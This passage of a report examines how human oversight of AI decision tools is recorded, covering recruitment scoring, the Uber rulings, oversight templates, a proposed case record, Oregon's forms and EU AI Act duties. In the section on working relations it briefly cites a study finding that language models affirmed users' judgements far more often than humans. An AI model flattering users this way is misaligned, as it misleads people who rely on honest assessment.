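# Documenting Human Overseers of AI: Roles, Decision Criteria and the Limits of Recorded Judgement

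## What does it mean to document human overseers, and who asks for it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system, check its output and step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and police forces do this, as do companies deciding whether to release AI models they have built. Documenting this oversight means recording who these people are, what they have the power to decide, which criteria they should apply and what they decided. Many legislators and regulators treat human oversight as a safeguard against faulty or unfair machine decisions. People outside the organisation who want to know whether the safeguard works usually have little evidence besides these records.

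The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report. An employer buys a tool that questions job applicants, scores their answers and sorts the applicants into red, amber and green. A hiring manager sees the colours and can open each applicant's answers. The employer has trained the manager to review all the scores, but in practice the manager concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers that the manager has merely rubber-stamped the red rejections.

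Suppose that a red applicant complains and the employer replies that "a person reviewed the decision". In a thin sense the reply is true, since a person saw the colour and clicked. The ICO applies a stricter test: the person must have had real influence over the decision before it took effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. To hold the employer's reply against that test, an outsider would need to know:

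- who the reviewer was, and whether the employer had given that person the power to put a red applicant through;
- what the reviewer knew about the job and about the tool's weaknesses;
- what the reviewer had on screen: the colour alone, or the answers and the CV as well;
- whether the reviewer opened the answers, and for how long;
- whether the review came before the rejection or only after the complaint;
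- what would have counted as a good reason to depart from the score;
- how often any reviewer had put a red applicant through.

Applicants seldom learn any of this. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO read for its *Key findings* were too vague to tell candidates how the employer was processing their information, and often contained only general remarks about the tools or a pointer to another company's privacy policy. The volume of applications also makes a thorough review of everyone unlikely. One employer in the same findings receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 early-career roles, and spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which summarises the exercise, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, although most of them believed otherwise. The evidence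 came from just over 30 employers who talked to the regulator voluntarily, outside any audit or investigation, so it cannot support an estimate of how common the problem is, although firms that volunteer are probably not the most careless ones.

The accuracy of the employer's reply has practical consequences for the applicant. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), people may ask how an employer reached an automated decision, contest it, and have a real person review it. Those rights apply to decisions in which no real person took part.

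### Overseers, reviewers and their records

An overseer is anyone whom an organisation has formally assigned to monitor an AI system and step in when needed, so an employee who happens to notice an odd output does not count. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure.

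A reviewer is an overseer who judges individual outputs, cases or proposals, as the hiring manager does. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation. Routine approval means signing off outputs without examining them, as happened with the red applicants.

Decision criteria are the rules, thresholds or considerations by which a reviewer should decide. They can be as exact as a cut-off score or as loose as "suitable for the role". Gaube and colleagues propose a definition of oversight that allows both, because it lets an overseer intervene based on professional judgement as well as established criteria or legal provisions. A reviewer may therefore be guided partly by considerations that were never written down.

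Human oversight can be documented in two kinds of record. A role record is a standing document that sets out who oversees what, and with what authority, competence and criteria. A case record covers a single decision: what the reviewer saw, what they decided and the reason they gave.

An organisation can document its overseers' roles well and still have no evidence of what they did in a particular case. Uber was in roughly this position before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, when four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber said its software flagged suspected fraud using dozens of rules and two employees from its risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But Uber could not explain what the employees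 had contributed in three of the drivers' cases, and the court held that software alone had made those decisions. Barristers at Fountain Court quote the finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, and the court accepted the interview as plausible evidence that a human had intervened.

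Regulators do not fully agree on what makes a review "meaningful". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the word in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) to mean active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The ICO's test is whether the reviewer has power and pays attention, whatever the result. A conscientious manager with full authority who makes the hiring decisions slightly worse would therefore pass the ICO's test but not meet the EDPS's definition. Records of authority and attention can show that a review passes the ICO's test, but the EDPS's definition also calls for evidence about how the decisions turned out.

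### Documentation, transparency and accountability

An organisation documents its human oversight by keeping a record of it, and is transparent when someone outside the organisation can read that record. A company may keep meticulous logs and release none of them, or publish a reassuring web page about human review without keeping any logs.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat record-keeping and disclosure as separate tasks. They use "reviewability" to mean keeping records that let people later examine a whole decision process, both human and technical. In their account, record-keeping runs through every step, from commissioning a system to investigating it. Disclosure comes at the end, when the organisation has to collect what it logged and present it in a form that the recipient can understand. They also describe an "unwitting" opacity, in which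 those responsible for a system never think to record its organisational side. This is harder to remedy than secrecy, because a court can order a company to hand over a file but cannot recover what a reviewer looked at if nobody noted it at the time.

Accountability requires more than a published record. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at securing redress. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny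 by any particular forum. An employer could put its entire hiring protocol online without having to answer questions about it.

Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. They require different information and judge it by different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. The rejected applicant's case could come before three of these forums.

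To decide a single dispute, a court needs the case record and enough of the role record to show that the reviewer could have decided otherwise. The three Uber drivers won because Uber could not supply the case record.

A regulator needs to compare many cases. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to open low-scoring candidates' responses, while in the same process a manager weighed up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers. Anyone who inspected only the successful candidate's file would find an exemplary review.

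The applicant needs much less information, in plainer words, but it has to be about the decision itself. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Amsterdam rulings against Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, reports the court's standard for automated decisions. The companies had to name the factors they had considered and the relative weight of each at an aggregated level, fully enough for the person to understand the reasons. The minutes of a procurement meeting, which a regulator might want, would not help the applicant. Applicants on their own are also a weak forum in Bovens's sense, because they can ask questions but usually need a court or regulator to impose consequences.

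Outsiders also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that no one can tell who did what. In the hiring case, a supplier built the tool, a recruiter set the weights for traits such as adaptability, and a manager clicked. An employer could point to any of them as the human in the process. The ICO rules out the people who configured the scoring, because they did their work long before any decision about a particular applicant and could not have altered it. Bovens says a forum can hold the organisation liable as a body, call its head to account, pick out any member, or judge each person by his or her own contribution. He considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it depends on knowing what each person did, and role and case records would supply that knowledge. These records can also protect reviewers. Gaube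 and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and a role record that sets out a reviewer's narrow powers makes it harder to blame that reviewer for everything.

Much of this demand comes from legislators. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies that restrict fully automated decisions and finds that 12 give people the right to have a human review such a decision and consider changing it. Enforcing these rules requires finding out whether a human really made the decision, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls "almost impossible" to prove from outside. The case of Uber's fourth driver suggests that this is slightly too strong, but the evidence that mattered there was an interview the driver had attended, and most reviews happen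 out of sight of the person they concern.

### Why a description of the model is not enough

Much research on making AI accountable focuses on the model, the part of the system that turns data into a score or a recommendation. Researchers publish its test results or try to explain how it reached an output. Cobbe and colleagues accept that this is useful, especially to engineers, but argue that problems often begin in the purpose the model serves, in mistaken assumptions about its use, and in the organisation around it.

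The hiring tools are an example of a fault in how a system is used. According to the ICO, many suppliers did not design or market their products to make decisions, but employers let them do so anyway. Even a flawless account of how such a tool computes its scores would not show whether the manager studied every application or none.

The grading of England's school exams in 2020 was flawed in both its purpose and its supervision. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades based on their schools' past results, and about 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Someone who read the formula closely could have worked out that it would mark down a strong pupil at a weak school, but not that the outside experts could only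 advise.

Cobbe and colleagues take their alternative from English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies. The judges generally examine how a decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the official named in law took the decision or handed it over entirely to somebody else, and whether that official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A judge can answer most of this without understanding how any model works, if somebody recorded what people actually did. Written procedures are a poor substitute for such records because daily practice tends to drift from them.

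### Three settings

Overseers work in three settings that call for rather different records.

Some overseers review single cases, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Gaube and colleagues, who give this example, call it real-time oversight because the reviewer can stop or change an output before it does harm. These reviewers make many small, similar decisions, so an auditor can count overrides and compare reviewers.

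Other overseers watch a system over time. A designer may track whether a model's performance is declining and eventually retrain it, and a clinical safety officer may do the same for a hospital. They work with aggregate figures over days or weeks, and can notice unfairness between groups that no single case would reveal. A useful record would include how far a figure can fall before someone must act, and what that person did when it fell that far.

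A third group decides whether a model is released at all. When a developer releases a general-purpose model to millions of people, no one will check most of the outputs, so the release decision may be the last point at which a human can hold anything back. The EDPS recognises oversight before deployment but regards real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That reasoning applies to systems where a person reviews every output. Release decisions are few and rest on forecasts about how people will use the model. An outsider therefore has few similar cases for comparison and must rely almost entirely on what the deciders wrote down about their evidence and reasons.

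### Automation bias

In all three settings overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. One cause is trust in the system's apparent expertise. Reviewers may also accept a recommendation because they fear being held responsible if they override it and it later proves correct. The EDPS argues that if reviewers accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, regardless of the organisation's formal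 structure. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

A log entry reading "reviewed and approved" looks the same whether the reviewer thought for ten minutes or immediately accepted the score. Any record of an overseer's work therefore raises the question of whether it accurately describes what happened. Another question is whether the applicant, the regulator or the court can obtain the record, understand it and use it to change something.

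## What should the records contain?

Outsiders can examine only what someone recorded, so the choice of fields comes before the question of access. Legislation requires some fields and leaves the rest to the organisation. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for the standing oversight arrangement that amounts to a detailed role record. Cobbe and colleagues cover the whole decision process. Their work suggests most of what a record of a single decision should contain, though neither group supplies a finished form for one.

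### A template for the role record

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the week-long seminar in Germany in 2025 where the template began. The template's designers separate the work an AI system does, which they call the task layer, from the supervision of that work, which they call the oversight layer.

The template starts with the task layer, which has four entries. One describes the task, its goals and what could go wrong. Another describes the AI system, including its inputs and outputs, how independently it runs and the conditions in which it tends to fail. The other two cover the people who use the system or are affected by it, and the organisation around them, including its reporting lines and rules. These entries don't yet cover oversight, but overseers need them to know which weaknesses to watch for.

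The oversight layer has a parallel set of entries: the oversight task, the technology that supports it (a warning system, say, and the ways in which that could itself fail), the personnel and the organisation. Under personnel there are separate fields for:

- competence, meaning the knowledge and skills that the overseer needs;
- authority, such as the power to halt the system;
- responsibility, which includes monitoring duties, the thresholds at which the overseer must act, and the procedure for escalating a problem to somebody else;
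- intentions, meaning the goals and priorities that guide the overseer.

The records should cover control, knowledge and intentions separately, because a person can easily have one without another. A technician may understand a fault but lack permission to switch anything off. The field for intentions, though it looks odd in a formal document, reflects Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz's argument at the seminar that overseers are effective only if they have enough control, enough knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and an honest entry under intentions would mention such a target.

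An organisation completes the oversight part once for each kind of oversight it uses. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight covers patterns over time, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, might use patients' reports to insist that the developers retrain a model. The entries describe roles, so one person can appear under several. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool and corrects its mistakes is both a user and an overseer.

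The last part of the template describes overseers' work as a four-step loop in which they monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. They then monitor the effects of the intervention too. The paper illustrates the loop with a tool for detecting bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed something, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. Over a longer period, a clinical safety officer follows the tool's error trends on a dashboard and considers their consequences for treatment. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it for others and inform the vendor.

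The template has fields for the routine at each step, covering which signals reach the overseer and how often, how the overseer interprets them, and which interventions are possible. Under "decide", the organisation states whether overseers follow fixed rules or their own judgement, and how they record their rationale. This part of the role record therefore has to describe what the case records will look like.

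A completed field can still mislead. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works only if the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening must also be feasible at the time, given its cost, the effort it takes and the harm that a mistaken intervention could do. If halting a system would close an emergency department, "can halt the system" describes the overseer's authority poorly, and a careful role record would mention that consequence.

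### The hiring case

Teams of co-authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the rating to decide whom to interview in person, but may ignore it.

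The weak point is the transcription. Poor sound leads to errors in the transcript, and the errors multiply when the applicant's first language is not English. A suitable applicant with a bad microphone and a foreign accent could therefore receive a low rating for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. Three kinds of overseer watch for this:

| Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
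|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Transcription errors, sound quality, accents and dialects, for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician (systemic) | Benchmarks over time, including shifts in the ratings of different groups | Warn the other overseers; stop the rating module |
| Compliance officer (compliance) | Whether problems that others report amount to unfairness | Warn the other overseers; stop the module; suggest remedies |

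According to Gaube and colleagues, writing down the roles and decision thresholds in this case exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which two formally designated overseers could each leave the matter to the other. They do not say which two, but it could easily happen to the manager and the technician. The manager finds a garbled transcript, disregards the rating for that applicant and assumes that the technician will notice if the problem is widespread. The technician sees that the ratings of non-native speakers are falling, though still within bounds, and assumes that managers are catching the bad ones. Neither tells the compliance officer, who therefore has nothing to assess.

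The finding is a good argument for filling in such a template, since each job description looks sensible when read alone. But the completed hiring case would not fix the problem it exposed. The field for the overseers' authority is missing. The technician should react when benchmarks are "critically out of bounds", but no figure is given. All the overseers decide at their own discretion and document their decisions by reporting to one another, so there is no log of individual cases. Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's working group on hiring had already said the authority of oversight roles must be clear.

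The co-authors left the cases unedited on purpose, to show that users can adapt the template, and they tell users to omit whatever does not apply. But this means an employer can skip the authority field, which the ICO's test for meaningful review depends on, and still have an impressive document. The air traffic control case handles authority better. It gives controllers and their supervisors the power to override a recommendation at once and to disable a malfunctioning system, and it lists unclear responsibility between the two groups as a risk.

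To settle the matter, an entry would have to be much more specific. It could say, for example (the figures are invented), that the manager must judge from the video if the transcription tool gets more than 20% of an applicant's words wrong. If that happens to more than one applicant in twenty in a week, the manager must tell a named technician, who must stop the rating module within a day. An outsider could then establish who failed to act. Finding the right figures would take some testing, which may be why the case has none.

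The evidence for the template is limited so far. Its designers filled in the examples themselves and did not test whether organisations that use it catch more faulty outputs. But they found that detailed answers required people who do the work, people who understand the technology and people who know about governance and ethics, so a role record that one compliance officer writes alone is likely to have gaps.

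### From commissioning to investigation

A role record describes an arrangement at one stage of a system's life. Cobbe and colleagues divide the whole process into four stages, each with its own steps and records.

Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing likely effects, and procurement. Its records include board minutes, consultants' reports and contracts. Model building runs from collecting data to training and testing the model, and its records should include managers' approval of the developers' choices. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences. Its records should show how the organisation trained its staff, what information the system gave them, what they did with it and how they told the person concerned. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, including who audited the system, why, and what changed as a result.

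Records from different stages can be more useful when read together. Suppose an employer's original business case described a hiring tool as a way to decide which applications to read first. If the case records then show managers rejecting people without opening their applications, a regulator can see that the tool's purpose changed and ask who approved the change. The case records alone would suggest that the managers were careless. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place.

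Cobbe and colleagues model their approach on English administrative law, and several of its rules translate readily into things to record. Judges can apply these rules even though officials have no general duty to give reasons. Officials may take advice but may not hand over the whole decision, so the record should show who decided and what advice that person had. Officials also may not rely on relevant information that is factually wrong, such as a garbled transcript. A reviewing body would need both the transcript and the recording to discover that a manager had relied on one. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the method of breaking a decision into parts that someone can inspect, but they do not propose to hold private employers to the legal standards for public bodies.

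To decide what is worth recording, they apply four tests. Information should be:

- *relevant* to the particular relationship of accountability, that is, to who owes an explanation to whom;
- *accurate*, which in their definition means correct, complete and representative;
- *proportionate* to the degree of detail that the recipient is likely to need;
- *comprehensible* to that recipient.

The definition of accuracy requires the records to be representative as a collection as well as individually correct. If an employer kept thorough files on successful applicants and almost nothing on the others, every file could be correct, but the collection would still be inaccurate because it would not represent how the employer treats most applicants.

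The tests can also conflict. A log of every click is more complete than a short summary, but it is less proportionate, and few applicants could make sense of it. Cobbe and colleagues want each organisation to resolve these conflicts case by case, which is reasonable given how much systems differ. But this lets the organisation judge what is proportionate when it may have an interest in keeping less. The framework would be safer if a regulator or the people affected had some say in that judgement, and Cobbe and colleagues do see a role for oversight bodies in defining good practice.

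### The fields of a case record

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission web forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, how confident the system appeared, which version of the model was running, and whether the clinician was able to intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that what the clinician saw and whether intervention was possible exist only at the moment of the decision. These are practitioners' posts with no official standing, and Phiri also uses the discussion to promote a recording framework. However, Uber lost a case against three drivers in Amsterdam because it lacked such evidence.

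*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

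Together, these demands suggest a case record with seven fields, besides the case number, date and reviewer's name. The entries below are for an invented decision. An employer is recruiting a shift planner with a tool like the one in the hiring case, and by default rejects applicants the tool rates below 50 per cent. The software hides the rating until the reviewer has entered a first view.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
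|---|---|---|
| System version | Rating module 4.2; transcription module 2.7; scoring weights of 3 March | Which system produced this rating, and whom else did it rate? |
| On the screen | Transcript; video, played for 7 of its 9 minutes; then the rating (38%) and a warning of poor sound. CV available but not opened | What did the reviewer have to go on? |
| Own view before seeing the rating | Invite | Did the rating change the reviewer's mind? |
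| Time spent | 12 minutes, 9 of them before the rating appeared | Did the reviewer have time to examine the material? |
| Decision | Invite to interview, against the default rejection | What happened to the applicant, and was it an override? |
| Reason | "Transcript loses most of answer 3. On the video the applicant describes planning shifts for 40 drivers, which meets criterion 2" | Which facts and criteria does the reviewer rely on? |
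| Power to intervene | May invite without approval; no rejection sent yet; six interview places left | Could the reviewer have changed the outcome at that moment? |

The software can fill in the version, the screen, the time and the state of the application, but the reviewer has to supply the first view, the decision and the reason. Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the forum discussion, similarly says that automated monitoring can verify that a review step took place but cannot supply the content of a judgement that nobody recorded.

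*System version* matters most when something goes wrong later. If the supplier discovers a fault in transcription module 2.7, the employer can find everyone it affected and review their applications again. The entry should also include the settings, because two employers using the same version may weight the same traits differently.

Under *On the screen*, the record should separate what the reviewer opened from what was only available. If it listed the applicant's answers as "available", even the rubber-stamped rejections in the ICO's example would look thorough.

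*Own view* is the most demanding field. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a reviewer who agreed with the system did so independently. It also lets the auditor find cases where a reviewer meant to invite someone, saw a low rating and then rejected the applicant. But reviewers have to study the material before they see the rating, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An employer with 10,000 applications could hardly do this for all of them, but might manage it for a random sample.

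It is also unclear whether forming a view first improves decisions. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI tool while the researchers made it less and less reliable. The physicians who formed their own view before seeing the tool's answer did no better than the others. In the final round, when the tool was always wrong, they did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. The study tested one skill in a laboratory, and over a third of the participants were still in training, so the results may not apply to hiring. The field is still useful as evidence of how far the system influences reviewers, but an employer should not assume that it also protects applicants.

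*Time spent* is easy to record but also easy to misread, because a page can stay open while the reviewer is away. *Decision* can be used to count overrides only if the record also includes the system's recommendation. *Reason* should give a fact and a criterion, as the example does, so that someone else can check in the video whether the applicant said what the reviewer recorded. An entry such as "Not suitable" gives neither. No form can guarantee that the stated reason is the one that moved the reviewer.

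*Power to intervene* belongs in both kinds of record. The role record shows that the manager may invite any applicant, and the case record shows whether the manager could use that power at the time. If the employer had already filled every interview place, the manager could not have invited this applicant despite having the authority to do so.

### Oregon's form

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form for state agencies that adopt AI, is much shorter, at two pages. An agency must state what its staff have to review, who may review it and who is responsible for final approval. The agency decides whether it is appropriate to keep a log of reviews, with the reviewer's name and the content reviewed, and whether it is necessary to check that log. In many cases an ordinary approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is enough.

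The first part is a modest record of roles. An April 2026 draft of the whole package, the State of Oregon's *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, did not require the form to identify who gives final approval. The later addition of that requirement makes it harder for two reviewers to leave a matter to each other, because one person has to answer for the result. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) requires the agency to have this documentation in place when it proposes a new use of AI, and the state's central technology office reviews the proposal. The procedure does not require that office to look later at what reviewers actually did.

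The form records very little about each case. Even an agency that keeps the optional log does not have to record the reviewer's first view, the time spent, the reason for the decision or whether the reviewer had the power to intervene. The form relies instead on the reviewer's conscience. Before releasing anything, reviewers should be able to say honestly that they are responsible and that "If this is wrong, it's on me". This may make some people more careful, but it gives an outsider nothing to check.

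The State of Oregon can reasonably defend its form on the grounds that the worked example is a low-risk internal use. In that example, staff check names, dates, amounts and conclusions for errors that would cause harm. For repetitive work, such as using software to read scanned pages, they may check a sample. Recording seven fields for every summary of an internal document would fail Cobbe and colleagues' test of proportionality. For higher-risk uses, the form calls for a more detailed account of the risks and of the human review.

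The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) includes some of what the form lacks. For AI that the public uses, an agency must publish a plain-language disclosure with the model's name and version, the points at which humans review its work, the routes of appeal and a dated log of notable changes. A person could therefore use the date on a decision letter to work out roughly which version was running. Agencies must also log every access and every request to the model when they process one class of sensitive data. An auditor could then find a complete record of what staff sent to the model but nothing about what the reviewer did with the answer.

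The hiring tool from the earlier example might not be subject to any of this. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) applies to generative AI, which produces new text or images, and to agentic AI, which pursues goals with little human involvement. It excludes systems that use only statistical modelling or machine learning. The policy therefore might not cover a tool that only scores applicants, but it would cover one that writes a paragraph about each of them, even though the score may have more influence on who gets an interview. Oregon's April draft listed the evaluation of people in employment among the higher-risk uses, but that classification matters only if the policy covers the system.

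### Working relations

All these forms treat oversight as the work of particular people with a particular system. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on how people deal with one another, drawing on Pakarinen and Huising's finding that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through networks of interaction. On this view, reviewers learn to spot bad outputs by arguing about cases with colleagues, working with developers, and having contact with the people the decisions affect, and professionals do not carry a fixed competence from one setting to another.

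Banks also expects AI to weaken these relations, because a precise-looking score or a fluent paragraph gives an impression of certainty, and professionals may then stop asking colleagues for advice and become less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. That study concerned conversations with language models and does not show whether a hiring manager with a fit rating consults anyone less than before, so this part of the argument is still a prediction.

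Banks's argument raises problems for templates, although Banks does not discuss them. The competence field describes an individual's skills and training. If competence depends on working relations, the entry can stay the same while the person's actual ability declines, for instance if an experienced colleague leaves or the team stops meeting. Records of authority have a similar weakness. In the hiring case, the manager may ignore the rating but reports to a group leader and is responsible for finishing the task quickly. Whether the manager feels free to spend 12 minutes on a low-rated applicant probably depends on that group leader, and no field would show this.

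Part of this can be recorded. Gaube and colleagues' template has entries for coordination and reporting between teams, and they suggest completing it in workshops, which would at least bring the manager and the technician together. A case record could also have a line for anyone the reviewer consulted. These entries can show that a channel exists or that a conversation took place, but not whether a junior reviewer would dare to contradict a senior one. To find that out, an auditor would have to interview people or watch them work.

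The objection is weaker when applied to case records. A court can use the screen log, the decision and the reason to determine whether an employee or the software rejected an applicant, without any theory of how the employee became competent. Banks's argument applies to using records to predict whether an oversight arrangement will work, for which a role record alone is weak evidence.

### The case against recording everything

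Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations against trying to fill these gaps by recording everything. This is partly because of the cost of storage, but mainly because an investigator with millions of log entries may be no better off than one with none. They draw on the "transparency paradox", the idea that too much visibility can make a process harder to understand. This can happen by accident, but sometimes an organisation deliberately hands over a huge number of files to hide the few that matter.

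Privacy is the other main concern. The invented case record is fairly short, but its "on the screen" entry refers to a video of someone's face and voice, and perhaps an account of why they left their last job. If such material were kept for every applicant, it would be valuable to thieves and, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, might also interest police and surveillance programmes. The risk is greatest for marginalised people, who may also most need a record if the system treats them unfairly. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want strict controls on who can open the records, and a separate log of who has opened them.

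One response is to record that something happened without recording its content. Oregon's April draft proposed this for certain criminal justice and tax data, allowing agencies without a compliant encrypted store to log only the user, the time and the amount of text processed. The rule does not appear in the final version of the higher-risk requirements. It would have protected the people in the files, but such a log contains too little information to answer most of the questions in the table above.

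A less drastic approach is to vary the detail. An employer could keep the version, the decision and the time for every applicant, which takes little space and reveals little, and complete all seven fields for a smaller number. That smaller group would include overrides and complaints, which somebody is likely to ask about, but it would also have to include a random sample of ordinary approvals and rejections. Without the sample, the employer would have almost nothing on the applicants whom a manager rejected at a glance and who never complained. The employer would have to draw the sample before the reviewers started work, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards what was on the screen.

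## What does the law require to be written down?

Few laws require a record as detailed as the seven-field case record described earlier. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules on the subject, but most of the documents it requires describe roles and arrangements, and none of its provisions requires a reviewer to record reasons for each case. An employer could therefore comply with the Act even if nobody noted at the time why a manager rejected a particular applicant.

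### Systems, parties and dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies most of its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, and Annex III lists these uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the examination of asylum claims. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already has to meet EU safety law.

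The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring case, the software company would be the provider and the employer the deployer.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

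According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 will come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. The recitals of the amending regulation extend this exemption to later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 from a supplier that never had to build in any logging. But hiring software changes often, and a significant design change ends the exemption.

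### What the provider writes

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up technical documentation covering at least the items listed in Annex IV. These include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, a basic description of the user interface, and the system's known limitations. The people responsible must also date and sign the test reports. This is one of the few places where the Act links named individuals to a judgement, but the judgement is about the system, not about any decision on an applicant.

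This documentation is for national authorities and "notified bodies", the independent organisations that certify some systems before sale. The provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms, those with fewer than 750 employees according to Orrick's summary.

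Article 14 deals with design. The provider must supply a system that overseers can stop, and must enable them to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. A hiring manager must therefore be able to override a rating, but the article does not require anyone to record the override.

The provider must describe these oversight measures in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer. Unless the system is used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, the provider must also enter the instructions in an EU database that is largely public. A rejected job applicant's lawyer, for example, could look up what the provider expected a hiring manager to check, and then ask the employer whether the manager had checked it.

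Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider to monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use. Beyond that, the provider largely decides what counts as an event. The article does not mention overrides, so a provider could plausibly log every rating that a tool produces without recording what a manager does with it. A regulator could still argue that overrides belong in the log, because a manager who keeps overriding a tool may have noticed a fault.

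Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. If someone complains after a year, the provider would still have its account of how oversight was supposed to work, but the deployer might have deleted the log of what happened.

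National authorities can obtain logs from the provider by making a reasoned request, and deployers must also cooperate with them. The authorities must then protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act gives the applicant no right to see the log.

### What the deployer writes

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These qualities are close to the headings of Gaube and colleagues' template, but the article does not require deployers to fill in a template or any other document, and it leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources. A deployer that wants to be able to prove compliance will probably write the assignment down, since a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It can choose how much to write, from one line in a job description to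 a detailed role record.

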